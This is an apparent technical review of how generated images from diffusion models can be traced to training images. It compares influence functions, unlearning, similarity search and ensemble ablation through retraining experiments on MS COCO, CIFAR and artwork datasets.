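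This shortcut partly assumes what is in dispute, that the most similar images have the most influence. The 10,000 candidates were the closest images in DINO's feature space, and the training procedure gave every other image the lowest possible rank. The authors justify this by saying that most training images do not contribute meaningfully to a given picture. But if an image that looks unrelated did have a strong influence, the network would have learned to rank it low. Before this training, caption similarity matched the unlearning rankings of the full training set better than image similarity did.

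In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) change both halves of the procedure. During unlearning, they keep training a copy of the model on the original images while raising its loss on the generated image, and stop when that loss nears the level of an untrained network. They then compare this copy with the original model on every training image, dividing the difference between their losses by the sum so that hard-to-denoise images don't dominate.

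The comparison uses the same noise for both models and for every training image, because an image's loss varies greatly with the noise and that variation can obscure the effect of unlearning. On MS COCO, using different noise each time reduced the method's accuracy by 19%, more than any other change tested.

### Measuring the change in the denoiser

In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) add noise to the generated image at many levels and consider how differently two denoisers would treat it, one trained on the whole training set and the other on the same set without a particular image. The "score" in the title is the direction in which a diffusion model moves a noisy image, and the score discrepancy is the average squared difference between the two denoisers' directions.

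They estimate this from gradients, much as in the influence formula, but square the result before averaging over noise levels. The final score therefore measures how strongly a training image affects the denoiser near the picture, but not whether it helped or hindered. They also trained a second network to reproduce the rankings from the diffusion model's internal activity. This network attributes a picture in less time than the diffusion model takes to generate it.

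Staying closer to the theory did not improve their rankings. Restoring two correction terms from the derivation changed accuracy by less than 1%, and restoring the size of each image's gradient lowered it by 6%. Replacing their curvature estimate with the kind that Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider better motivated lowered it by 5%. These departures from the theory improve a ranking, but the scores no longer measure amounts of influence. A method that discards gradient size may find the most influential images, but we cannot add up its scores to compare 10 close images with 990 ordinary ones.

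Some methods need no access to the model. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) scores training images by how closely their patches match patches of the generated image, an approach similar to the patch rules that predict what convolutional denoisers do. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs, its results closely matched those of gradient-based methods. Similarity can thus be a good substitute for influence on small images, if we compare patches rather than whole images.

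### Grading the estimates

Researchers usually check influence estimates with the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. They draw random halves of the training set, train new models on each half, and measure those models' loss on the generated image. They also add up the estimated influence of the images in each half to predict how the halves will rank by loss. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and measured results. It is 1 if the predicted order is right and about 0 if the predictions are no better than chance.

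The table gives results from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, with damping tuned for each method that uses it. CIFAR-2 contains two of CIFAR-10's ten categories, and ArtBench is a collection of artworks.

| Predictor | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity in CLIP's feature space | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| TRAK | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| D-TRAK | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Influence function with K-FAC | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
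| One model retrained on each half | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

Similarity in CLIP's feature space predicts almost nothing. Influence functions do better but are still weak. The last row shows how well one retrained model predicts the average of several others trained on the same half of the data, so even actual retraining gives noisy predictions. The influence estimates come quite close to that row's score on ArtBench but reach only about half of it on the other two datasets. Tuning the damping requires the retraining that these methods are meant to avoid. Without tuning, D-TRAK's scores fell to 0.01 or less, while K-FAC's hardly changed.

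A high LDS shows that a method has found the images with unusual individual influence, but it is not evidence that the rest matter little. If every training image had the same influence, all the halves would have the same predicted total, and there would be no order to test. In the two-feature example, the close images and the ordinary images have the same total influence. But when a half has two extra close images and two fewer ordinary ones, its predicted total rises by 0.2 because of the close images and falls by only 0.002 because of the ordinary ones.

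Wang and colleagues object that the LDS also assumes the influences of training images add up, which is not true of feature matching or of their unlearning method. They prefer to remove the top-scored images, retrain the model, and look at the picture it then generates.

### Influence changes as the picture forms

Georgiev and colleagues calculate separate scores for each denoising step, using the denoiser's current estimate of the finished image. The same training image can help at an early step and hinder at a later one.

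In their example, a generated horse took shape between steps 650 and 500. Around step 575, horses began to appear among the training images with the most positive influence. By about step 500, when the generated horse was settled, the images with the most negative influence also showed horses.

A training image that resembles the generated picture can therefore have negative influence. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that once the model is certain to draw a horse, no training image can change that, but photographs of horses can still affect undecided features, such as the animal's colour. Images without horses may no longer affect those features. A photograph of a brown horse might then make a white horse less likely. A similarity search would count that photograph as a source of the white horse, even if the model would have been more likely to produce the white horse without it.

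The influential training images also depend on which part of the generated image we ask about. When Georgiev and colleagues limited the calculation to one region, the top training images related only to what was in that region.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing How, Not Just Which*, argue that a single score doesn't show when during generation a training image has its effect, or what it affects. To isolate one attribute, such as colour, they run the denoiser twice on the same noisy image, with prompts that differ only in that attribute, and record how the denoiser's internal activity differs between the two runs at successive steps. Training images that produce a similar record score highly.

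They tested this on a model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles by having it generate a red triangle. No training image showed a red triangle, so the model had to learn the shape and the color from different images. About 92% of the method's ten top-ranked images for shape were triangles, compared with 34% for TRAK. The test checks whether the top-ranked images share the attribute, which is weaker evidence of influence than showing that the generated image changes when they are removed from the training set.

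### How concentrated influence is

The best available figures on how much of the total influence comes from the top 1% of training examples are for language models. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of training sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. These sequences therefore averaged 12 to 52 times the mean positive influence, while the other 99% accounted for 48% to 88% of the total. As in the two-feature example, a few examples were far more influential individually, but the rest often had more influence in total. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the outputs they examined from many training examples collectively, not from one or a handful.

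*STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) reports that influence in language models is concentrated in a small fraction of the training examples. The method estimates how removing various subsets of the training data would affect an output, then infers each example's influence from those estimates. With about 11.4 million examples and only 1,000 subsets, countless combinations of influences would fit, so the method favours those in which most examples have no influence. This preference is partly why its scores are concentrated.

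*Computational Copyright* (2023) added up influence over many outputs by simulating royalties for 500 pieces of music generated by a model trained on 28,000 pieces. When the 500 most influential training pieces for each output shared its royalties equally, the top 1% of the training set received 2.6% of the money. When more influential pieces received more, the top 1% received 10.8%. The influence scores were the same in both cases, so the concentration of payments depends heavily on the payment rule.

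For image generators, the evidence is less direct and concerns whether the same training images rank as influential for every picture. *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2023), an earlier paper by Dai and Gifford, found that CelebA seemed to contain many "generally influential" images, which appeared in the top ten for several faces. Such images might supply something that all faces need, but they can also be an artefact of the method. *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a gradient-based method called Diffusion-TracIn returned exactly the same top images for a wide range of pictures. In one case, it listed handwritten digits as influences on a picture of an aeroplane. The paper traces the problem to a bias from the noise levels used in the calculation, and a corrected version gave more varied lists.

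Serrà and colleagues found that the lists of top training images for different generated pictures overlapped little more than randomly chosen lists would. They also found that two attribution methods rarely agreed on more than 35% of the top images for the same picture. Any measured concentration of influence therefore likely depends on the method as well as the model.

### Objections to influence estimates

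The derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. The loss of a real network has many low points and flat directions, and developers usually stop training before reaching a low point. Damping makes the calculation possible anyway, but *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that such fixes change what the formula measures, so it no longer predicts the effect of removing one example and retraining.

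Unrolled differentiation, a more faithful alternative to influence functions, follows an actual training run and calculates how a small change in one example's importance would have altered each update. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate unrolled differentiation for long enough training runs, even if the loss is not bowl-shaped. This may explain why influence functions work as well as they do in conditions they were not derived for.

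They also argue against trying to estimate a single counterfactual model, because training twice on the same data gives two different models. Removing an example changes the whole range of models that training might produce. In a small artificial problem, removing one data point barely changed the average prediction but made individual models' predictions vary much more, so a score based on the average would have rated that point as unimportant.

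Group effects are a problem even when training involves no chance. In the two-feature example, a close image scores only 0.1 because nine others supply the same feature. As we remove these images one by one, the curvature falls from 10 to 9 to 8 and so on, and the score of each remaining image rises, reaching 1 for the last. Adding up the original scores predicts that removing nine images will raise the loss by 0.9, but recalculating after each removal gives 1.93. Individual scores are therefore least reliable for sets of near-duplicates, where it matters most whether we remove one image or all of them.

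The estimates can also have the wrong sign or size. In diffusion experiments by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, influence functions often predicted that removing a group of training images would improve the loss on a generated image, but removing images nearly always made it worse. The formula can't capture this general harm from having less data because its scores add up to zero over the whole training set, so it predicts no change on average when a random half is removed. The researchers concluded that the estimates are useful for exploring a model but not yet accurate enough for copyright cases.

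They also found that when the training set was large enough, the probability of generating a given picture hardly changed, whichever half of the set they removed. There may then be little influence for any method to detect, at least when the removed images are chosen at random.

*What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) found similar problems in music. It trained a music generator on the catalogues of 22 artists, then trained 22 more versions, each without one artist. It compared the actual changes in loss with influence estimates and found that, for several artists, one method gave a positive score and another a negative one. The paper calculates that current methods provide about 10% of the economic benefit of attribution accurate enough for royalties.

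Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions pick out the right training examples. They used small language models, for which they could remove every training sentence with a chosen property, such as the use of a reflexive pronoun ("The boy hurt himself"). They trained one model on all the text and another without those sentences, and checked that only the first had learned the property. They then looked at whether influence functions traced the first model's behaviour back to the removed sentences.

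The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but some did not have the property. The number that had it, and the way the others were relevant, varied with the property, the size of the model and the curvature approximation. A relevant sentence without the property may still deserve a high rank, since a model can learn from indirect evidence. The test works best for properties that a model learns from identifiable examples. If a model learned something from the whole training set, there would be no separate group of examples to remove and no correct list to check the scores against.

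## Retraining without the images that seem to matter most

The direct way to check a ranking of training images, by influence or by similarity, is to remove the top-ranked images and retrain. The first test in the thought experiment does this with a ranking by similarity, and the second removes the same number of random images instead.

### Removing up to 4,000 photographs

Wang and colleagues, who developed the unlearning method, ran both tests on a text-to-image model trained on 118,287 captioned photographs from MS COCO. They generated 110 pictures, each from a different caption outside the training set. For each picture they ranked the training photographs in a dozen ways, some by similarity and some by estimated influence. Because training had also used mirror images, they scored each photograph and its mirror image and kept the higher score.

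They then removed the top 500, 1,000 or 4,000 photographs from each list and trained a new model on the rest. Even the largest removal left 96.6% of the training set. Each combination of picture, ranking and number removed needed its own model, which took about 16 hours of GPU time to train, and the experiments took about 77,000 GPU hours in all. For comparison, they also trained ten models for each removal size after removing the same number of photographs at random.

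They measured the damage in three ways. The increase in loss is how much worse the new model is at denoising the original picture. The other two compare that picture with the one the new model generates from the same seed and caption. One is the mean squared difference between their pixels, and the other is their similarity in CLIP's feature space, where 1 is a perfect match. The table gives the results for 4,000 photographs. Its third column is explained below.

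| How they chose the 4,000 photographs | Increase in loss (thousandths) | Share of the best excess over random | Pixel difference (hundredths) | CLIP similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.5 | 0% | 4.0 | 0.79 |
| Pixel similarity | 4.0 | 8% | 4.9 | 0.77 |
| Caption similarity | 5.5 | 32% | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| CLIP image similarity | 6.4 | 46% | 5.2 | 0.68 |
| DINO image similarity | 8.1 | 73% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
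| TRAK | 7.1 | 57% | 4.7 | 0.75 |
| D-TRAK | 9.6 | 97% | 7.8 | 0.64 |
| Unlearning | 9.8 | 100% | 6.1 | 0.64 |

On all three measures, removing similar photographs did more damage than removing random ones. The closest images therefore had a special role in these pictures, but the size of that role depends heavily on how "closest" is defined.

### Why random removal has an effect

Removing 500 random photographs raised the loss by 3.5 thousandths, and removing 4,000 raised it by the same amount. If the missing photographs had caused the increase, removing more of them should have raised the loss further. The likelier cause is retraining itself. The original model generated the target, so it denoises that image particularly well. Because training involves chance, a new model will probably denoise it slightly worse, whatever photographs it learns from.

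Another test by Wang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave 99 unrelated captions to models retrained without a target's most influential photographs. The pictures differed from the original model's by 0.041 at every K, from 500 photographs removed to 4,000, which is about as much as after a random removal.

In this experiment, a CLIP similarity of 0.79 counts as no change, which is a looser match than between independently trained CIFAR-10 models. The useful measure is how much more the generated image changes after removing the training images that seem to matter most than after removing random ones.

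### How much similarity captures

Unlearning found the photographs whose removal did the most damage by the loss measure, with an excess of 9.8 − 3.5 = 6.3 thousandths. The excess for pixel similarity is 0.5 thousandths, or 8% of the excess for unlearning, compared with 46% for CLIP and 73% for DINO. The assumption that the most similar images are the most influential is therefore nearly right when similarity is measured with DINO, but almost entirely wrong when it is measured by pixels.

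Newer or more specialised vision networks did not help much. DINOv2, the successor to DINO, scored 6.3, well below the original. Versions of CLIP and DINO trained further to recognise known influences, using the customised Stable Diffusion models from the group's earlier work, scored 6.9 and 8.1 respectively. The extra training did not change DINO's score.

Influence scores weren't reliably better than similarity either. DINO beat TRAK, and it easily beat DataInf, another influence method, which scored 3.9. When Wang and colleagues left out the part of their method that protects other images during unlearning, the method did no better than removing images at random. They also chose their method's settings based on how well it performed in these tests, an advantage that off-the-shelf DINO didn't have.

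The comparison changes again if we look at the pictures instead of the loss. By CLIP similarity, DINO did as well as unlearning or D-TRAK. By pixel difference, D-TRAK was far ahead, and DINO's improvement over random was only half as large. *Diffusion Attribution Score* offers a reason for such disagreements. In a small test with 60 pictures, the change in loss correlated only weakly (0.26) with the pixel distance between the old and new pictures. Two of the five pictures that changed most had almost no change in loss. The figure of 73% therefore describes the model's ability to denoise the target, which is only loosely related to how different the new picture looks.

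These percentages also depend on the best available method, whose excess is the denominator, so a method that found more damaging photographs would lower all of them. Liu and colleagues report that their 2026 method, which estimates changes in the denoiser, outperformed unlearning-based attribution in retraining tests on two of three datasets. The shares for similarity are therefore better read as upper limits.

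### What the removed photographs had supplied

The photographs that unlearning ranked highest resembled the generated pictures. For a picture of a bus, they tended to show buses facing the same way, and for a picture of skiers, a similar number of skiers in similar poses. The other rankings also returned visually similar photographs, but matched these details less consistently. So the gap between DINO and unlearning is partly a difference in which kinds of resemblance they rank highly, and it doesn't mean that the generated pictures came from photographs that look nothing like them.

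Removing these photographs mostly affected the target. For 40 of the targets, Wang and colleagues also gave the retrained models the 100 captions most similar to the target's caption. With 4,000 photographs removed, the target's CLIP similarity to the original was 0.61, while pictures from the similar captions averaged 0.83. A model that could no longer reproduce one particular bus could still generate other buses much as before. Those other pictures became slightly less similar to the originals as the number of removed photographs rose from 500 to 4,000, so the largest removals had begun to affect the subject more broadly.

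Some pictures must have depended on their closest photographs far more than others did. For the DINO removals, the standard error of 0.35 across 110 pictures implies a standard deviation of about 3.7, not much less than the average excess of 4.6.

### Retraining tests on smaller collections

Georgiev and colleagues had earlier found clearer evidence in favor of influence. They took 50 pictures generated by a CIFAR-10 model and 50 by an MS COCO model. For each picture, they removed 200, 500 or 1,000 training images and retrained the model. The original model then denoised the picture down to step 400, the retrained model continued to step 300, and the original model finished.

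Repeating this gave 5,000 pictures. They compared these with 5,000 from the original model alone, using FID, a standard measure of the difference between two collections of images, and subtracted the change that came from retraining on the full set. At every K, removing the images that TRAK ranked highest had a larger effect than removing the closest images by CLIP or pixel similarity. TRAK also did better in a second test, in which retrained CIFAR-10 models generated 60 pictures from the beginning.

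However, CLIP and pixel similarity are weaker baselines than DINO. Wang and colleagues also tested this step-by-step version of TRAK, and at K = 4,000 it raised the loss by only 5.7, less than either CLIP or DINO similarity. They suggest that it did badly because it uses a single noise level while the loss covers them all. Georgiev's team had mainly tested it near the step it was designed for.

*Diffusion Attribution Score* compares influence methods only with each other and with random removal. For each of 60 pictures per dataset, the researchers removed 1,000 of the 5,000 training images and retrained the model. On CIFAR-2, which contains only cars and horses, the retrained models' pictures had a median CLIP similarity to the originals of 0.84 when TRAK chose the images to remove, 0.77 with D-TRAK and 0.71 with the paper's own method. On a set of ArtBench paintings, the figures were 0.94,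 0.88 and 0.83.

To save time, the researchers in the same paper also tried calculating influence only for the 1,000 CIFAR-2 images closest to each picture by CLIP similarity, and scoring the other 4,000 as zero. On generated pictures, this lowered the LDS from 0.30 to 0.23. CLIP similarity therefore appears to be a reasonable way to narrow down the training images, even though it ranks them poorly. The other four-fifths of the images still contained information that the method could use.

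### When similar patches beat an influence estimate

The best result for similarity comes from *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, whose method compares patches without using the model. The paper tested 60 pictures on each of two datasets, CIFAR-2 and 5,000 CelebA faces, removing 1,000 training images per picture before retraining. Removing the images chosen by patch similarity changed the pictures most. On CIFAR-2, the median pixel distance between the old and new pictures was 8.43 with patch similarity, 7.68 with D-TRAK and 6.68 with CLIP similarity. On CelebA, the distances were 14.38, 13.18 and 10.30.

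In one example, the target image was a car. The retrained model still produced a car after a random set of images was removed, or after the images closest to the target by CLIP similarity were. When the images ranked highest by patch similarity or D-TRAK were removed instead, it produced something between a car and a horse.

This is good evidence for a modified version of the "closest images" view. Comparing whole images by subject misses many of the images that matter, but comparing them patch by patch can find a set whose removal does at least as much damage as removing the set chosen by an influence estimate. The patch theories of denoising predict roughly this result.

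The win over D-TRAK depends on the measure, though. By CLIP similarity, removing the images D-TRAK chose changed the pictures slightly more, with 0.91 against 0.92 on CIFAR-2 and 0.93 against 0.94 on CelebA. D-TRAK also had the higher LDS on both datasets. Patch similarity may be better at finding training images that determine the exact layout and colours, which strongly affect pixel distance.

The method is also less independent of trained models than it sounds, because the researchers chose its patch sizes by checking which ones best predicted the results of retraining. At the higher noise levels they chose patches up to 21 pixels across, which cover about 43% of a CIFAR-2 picture, so part of the method comes close to comparing whole images.

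The method also gives the same scores for every model trained on a given collection, so it would identify the same sources for a model that copied an image as for one that had learned only general statistics. Its success here shows that resemblance predicted influence in small models without prompts, but not whether patch similarity would do as well on a large text-to-image model.

### How many images to remove

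The MS COCO results at different values of K give some idea of how widely influence is spread. The table shows, in thousandths, how much higher the loss was when images were removed by each ranking rather than at random.

| Ranking | 500 removed | 1,000 removed | 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel similarity | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CLIP image similarity | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| DINO image similarity | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
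| TRAK | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Unlearning | 2.1 | 3.2 | 6.3 |

With photographs selected by unlearning, removing the first 1,000 added 3.2 to the loss, and removing the next 3,000 added another 3.1. On average, a photograph in the second group had about a third of the effect of one in the first. With DINO's selection, removing the next 3,000 raised the loss slightly more than removing the first 1,000. The loss was still rising at 4,000, so even if the closest images matter most to these pictures, that group would have to include thousands of photographs.

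The share that similarity captures also grows with K. DINO captures 62% of the best excess at 500 photographs, 66% at 1,000 and 73% at 4,000, while CLIP's share rises from 33% to 46%. Some rise is inevitable because every ranking removes the same photographs once K reaches the size of the whole set. A study that reports only one large K will therefore tend to overstate how well similarity picks out the few most important images.

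Wang and colleagues also removed random photographs in larger and larger numbers, until almost none were left. They had to remove roughly a hundred times as many random photographs as chosen ones to raise the loss on these pictures by the same amount. Matching the 500 chosen with unlearning took about 57,500, nearly half of the collection, and matching DINO's top 500 took about 44,300.

A random half of the collection includes about half of the 500 most influential photographs, so some of the damage from the random removal probably came from losing those. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the 500 and the 57,500 contributed equally. Isolating the effect of the less influential photographs would require removing tens of thousands of them while keeping the influential ones.

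### Why small training sets exaggerate the effect

The CIFAR-2 and CelebA tests removed 20% of the training set, compared with at most 3.4% in the MS COCO test. If CIFAR-2's 5,000 images are split about evenly between cars and horses, for example, removing the 1,000 that matter most for a picture of a car could take away 40% of the cars, leaving 1,500 cars and 2,500 horses. If the retrained model's picture then turns partly into a horse, that might be due more to the imbalance than to the loss of any particular cars.

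Removing 1,000 random images is not a fair comparison here, because it takes about 500 from each category and leaves the balance between them unchanged. Removing 1,000 random cars would be fairer. If that turned the picture into a horse just as often as removing the closest cars does, the closest cars would have mattered only because they were cars.

Random removals can also have large effects when the training set is small. In the 60-picture test of loss against pixel distance, which used random removals from CIFAR-2, two of the largest distances were about 14.5 and 15.3. The paper's best method for choosing images gave a typical distance of 10.6, apparently on the same scale. Targeted removal still has a larger effect on average, but one striking before-and-after pair from a small dataset is weak evidence by itself.

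Results can differ even between studies of the same small dataset. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* and *Diffusion Attribution Score* both tested 60 generated pictures by removing the 1,000 CIFAR-2 images that D-TRAK ranked highest for each one and retraining. The first reports a CLIP similarity of 0.91 afterwards, and the second reports 0.77. They used different pictures and probably different D-TRAK settings, so comparing methods within each study is safer than comparing numbers between them.

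MS COCO is less prone to these problems, but they can still occur. If a subject appears in only a few thousand of the photographs, taking out 4,000 could remove most of its examples. Pictures from similar captions changed little, which suggests this was not typical, but it may explain some of the largest effects.

### Sets that no ranking can find

All these tests score training images one at a time and remove the top K. The set of K images whose removal would do the most damage may be quite different. Suppose photographs A and B are redundant, like the two of the unusual lighthouse, so that removing either one does nothing but removing both raises the loss by 10. Removing photograph C or D alone raises the loss by 2, and removing both raises it by 4. An accurate ranking of single images puts C and D at the top, so an experimenter who removes the top two measures an increase of 4 and misses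 the pair whose removal would have raised the loss by 10.

Testing every set of 500 photographs from the 118,287 is infeasible, because the number of such sets has about 1,400 digits and each would need its own model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that groups of images may interact in ways their scores don't capture. *Diffusion Attribution Score* assumes that a group's influence is the sum of its images' influences, and lists this as a limitation.

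Retraining results therefore give a lower limit on how much removing K training images could change a generated picture. If removing the 500 top-ranked images barely changes the picture, removing a different 500 might still change it completely. This uncertainty favours the view that a small part of the training set largely determines the picture, because the most influential 500 images must have at least as large an effect as the 500 that were tested.

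Similarity may have an advantage here. If A and B both resemble the target, a similarity search ranks both highly, so they are removed together, even though neither has any influence alone. This could explain why DINO overtook TRAK as K increased. Removing TRAK's top 500 photographs did more damage than removing DINO's (1.7 versus 1.3), but at 4,000 photographs DINO's did more (4.6 versus 3.6). The experiment did not test this explanation, and TRAK's rankings might instead become less accurate further down the list.

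### What the other 96% contributed

Even if a picture needed something in the 4,000 removed photographs, the 114,287 others may have been just as necessary. Suppose a picture of a lighthouse depends both on the shape of a rare lantern room, which only the closest photographs show, and on how objects look at dusk, which the model learned from the others. Removing either group would ruin the picture, so if we measured each group's contribution by the damage its removal caused, the contributions would add up to 200%.

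Redundancy also makes it hard to see what the common photographs contributed, because many similar ones remain in the training set. Removing a few thousand photographs still leaves plenty that show evening light, but perhaps none of a bus at one particular angle.

The ArtBench experiment is an extreme case. Researchers took a finished Stable Diffusion model and adapted it to 5,000 paintings by training a small set of additional weights. They then removed 1,000 of the paintings and repeated only the adaptation. The generated pictures changed, so the adapted model had depended on those paintings. But the model had first learned to generate images by training on Stable Diffusion's much larger collection, and the test removed none of those images.

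## Removing each image in turn by switching off parts of a model

Each removal in a retraining test needs a new model, so the test covers only images that a ranking has already selected. Testing all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images one at a time would take 50,001 models, one for each removal and one trained on everything. *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024) describes a way to do this with 22 models.

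Their generator is an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained separately on its own selection of the images. At every denoising step, all these component models estimate the noise in the same noisy picture, and the program averages their estimates. To remove a training image, the program switches off every component that trained on it and generates the picture again from the same noise with the remaining components. None of these trained on the image, so together they form a true counterfactual model without any retraining.

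### Four components and six images

Dai and Gifford assign each training image to a different combination of components, with the same number of components in every combination, so that they can remove one image without losing others. If each component had its own separate share of the training set, switching one off would remove every image in that share.

With four components, A to D, there are six ways to choose two of them, which is enough for six images:

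| Image removed | Components switched off | Images seen by the remaining two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | C saw 2, 4, 6; D saw 3, 5, 6 |
| 2 | A and C | B saw 1, 4, 5; D saw 3, 5, 6 |
| 3 | A and D | B saw 1, 4, 5; C saw 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | B and C | A saw 1, 2, 3; D saw 3, 5, 6 |
| 5 | B and D | A saw 1, 2, 3; C saw 2, 4, 6 |
| 6 | C and D | A saw 1, 2, 3; B saw 1, 4, 5 |

In every row, the other five images all remain, because each image is in exactly two components and no two images share the same pair. Image 4 would disappear along with image 1 only if both components that saw image 4 had also seen image 1, which would mean the two images had the same pair.

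The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of components. There are 705,432 combinations with 22 components and 11 to each image, and 2.7 million with 24 components and 12 to each image. The same scheme can remove a group of images, such as all the paintings by one artist, if every image in the group has the same combination.

Dai and Gifford trained 23 such ensembles, each on between 256 and 162,770 images. The images were handwritten digits, clothing, small colour photographs, celebrity faces and artworks. Every ensemble had 22 or 24 components, each trained on about half of the ensemble's training set.

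An ensemble is only worth studying if it generates images about as well as an ordinary model, and these roughly did. Measured by FID, where lower is better, the ensemble trained on 256 digits scored 6.2, compared with 4.5 for a single model. With 8,192 digits, the ensemble scored 2.0 and the single model 3.7. Dai told MIT that ensembles do very poorly with little data but scale better than ordinary diffusion models. The preprint's figures are less clear-cut, since the ensemble was still slightly worse on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, at 5.0 against 4.2.

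### Comparing ablation with retraining

Dai and Gifford tested whether switching off components has the same effect as retraining, using 384 images of digits and 384 of clothing. For each set, they trained an ensemble of 16 components and 385 ordinary models, one on the full set and 384 that each left out a different image. To minimize the effect of chance on the comparison, they gave the ordinary models the same initial weights and training order, and replaced each missing image with a black square.

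For each of 1,024 generated images, they then listed the eight closest training images by pixel distance and the eight whose removal changed the generated image most. In one of the two sets, the two lists shared at least one training image for 272 generated images under ablation and 283 under retraining, compared with about 159 expected from random lists. In the other set, the counts were 296 and 306.

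So the two methods relate to visual similarity in much the same way, but this doesn't show that they identify the same images. Dai and Gifford compared each method with a list of look-alikes instead of directly with the other, because an ensemble and a single model are different generators. Both methods could overlap with that list about 27% of the time and still disagree about which images matter. The overlap is also low. Even with only 384 training images, the eight closest images and the eight most influential ones usually had none in common.

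The preprint also describes a shortcut called differential ablation, which calculates how the picture responds when each component's share of the average rises or falls slightly, then extrapolates to estimate the effect of switching components off. Its top eight overlapped with the look-alikes for 838 of the 1,024 pictures, far more often than the top eight from the ablation it is meant to approximate. Dai and Gifford warn against treating agreement with look-alikes as a sign of accuracy, but the gap is still odd. One possible explanation is that switching off half the components disturbs the picture in ways unrelated to the missing image, and the shortcut avoids some of this by considering only small changes.

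### Similarity and influence part ways

Dai and Gifford tested the connection between resemblance and influence in both directions. First they used the shortcut to find the most influential training image, person or artist for 1,000 pictures from each ensemble. These tended to look like the generated picture when the training set was small, but the resemblance weakened with larger sets.

For up to 100 pictures per ensemble, the researchers carried out every possible removal and ranked the removals by how much they changed the picture. With small training sets, removing the training image most similar to the picture usually ranked near the top. As the sets grew, its rank became close to random. In the set of 8,192 digits, some generated digits had very close matches, but removing the match made no visible difference. The evidence is thin for the two sets of 50,000 colour photographs, because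 a full set of removals took days of computing and the researchers completed only six pictures for each.

A look-alike may lose its place at the top of the ranking because other images have become more important, or because no single image matters any longer and the ranking reflects only tiny differences. Dai and Gifford favour the second explanation.

In their 2026 study, the researchers measured how often the nearest visual match is the wrong answer, and this false attribution rate rises towards 1 as training sets grow. Kaptur's *Can AI images be traced back to their sources*, an article for people who license images, calls this the finding that matters most and concludes that the nearest match is "almost never the actual cause". But if no removal visibly changes the picture, the image at the top of the ranking is hardly the actual cause either. Although the high rate is good evidence that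 the model could do without the nearest match, it does little to show that the picture came from some other image.

It also doesn't contradict the retraining experiments on MS COCO, where removing look-alikes did more damage than removing random photographs. Those experiments removed at least 500 photographs at a time, and removing the 500 closest look-alikes can do damage even if removing only one does little.

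### Attribution decay

Dai and Gifford use a single measure of how much any one source matters, the counterfactual radius. It is the largest distance between a generated picture and any version of it made with one source removed. They call a picture unattributable if the radius is zero, meaning the picture comes out identical whichever source is removed, and nearly unattributable if the radius is too small for anyone to notice.

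Exactly unattributable pictures are rare. Dai and Gifford found 14 among 3,731 generated digits. Their model's pixels could only be black or white, so rounding removed slight changes. They also built this ensemble differently from the others, dividing about 60,000 digits at random into 190 groups and training each of 20 components on about a tenth of the data. Removing a group therefore switched off only about two components.

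Nearly unattributable pictures become more common as the training set grows. According to MIT, the 2026 study used 24 ensembles, trained on sets of 256 to more than 160,000 images, and found that the radius shrinks along an inverse power law, a pattern the researchers call attribution decay. Each tenfold increase in the training set divides the radius by about the same factor. The preprint extends the trend to 100 million images, which gives a radius of about 7 for a colour picture 256 pixels square. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is an invisible difference, typically about 1.6% in each colour value.

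In the preprint, the trend was clear for pixel distance and for CLIP's feature space. It was less certain for two measures based on DINO, where a slope as steep as the one observed would arise by chance about 6% and 14% of the time. MIT reports that the 2026 results were statistically significant whether images were compared pixel by pixel or by meaning.

The pattern was the same when the researchers removed every image of one person or every work by one artist. Kaptur reports that they did this for people in six of the ensembles and for artists in two. These removals are still small. On average, in the preprint's largest sets, a person accounts for about 20 of 162,770 photographs and an artist for about 24 of 50,000 works.

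Pictures from the same collection can also differ greatly in how much they change when one artist's work is removed. Kaptur's example of a traceable picture comes from a model trained on 1,336 artworks. The closest training image was a 15th-century work thought to be by either Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and the picture changed substantially when the researchers removed all of Campin's work. The preprint lists a collection of 1,336 artworks by 744 artists. MIT's announcement shows a portrait from a model trained on the work of 744 artists, surrounded by more than 200 almost indistinguishable versions, each made without one artist's work. The power law describes the average radius for a training set of a given size, so it can't show whether a particular picture has a traceable source.

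### What else changes when half the model is off

Removing one training image from a 22-component ensemble switches off 11 components. The generated image may then change because the training image was removed or because half of the generator was switched off.

The second effect can be large. In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, their first paper on the method, Dai and Gifford trained seven components on seven kinds of digit, using each kind to train three of the components. Removing the kind of digit shown in a picture turned it into a different digit 93% of the time, while removing some other kind did so 43% of the time. A model should hardly need 8s to draw a 1, so much of that 43% probably came from running on four components instead of seven. They acknowledged that they could not tell how much, and that they could guarantee only that the remaining components had not been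 trained on the removed images.

Removing an image can also make some of the remaining images count for more than others. In the six-image example, removing image 1 leaves image 6 in both remaining components and images 2 to 5 in one each. Dai and Gifford proved that keeping the remaining images equally represented after every removal takes at least as many components as there are images, which would cancel the saving.

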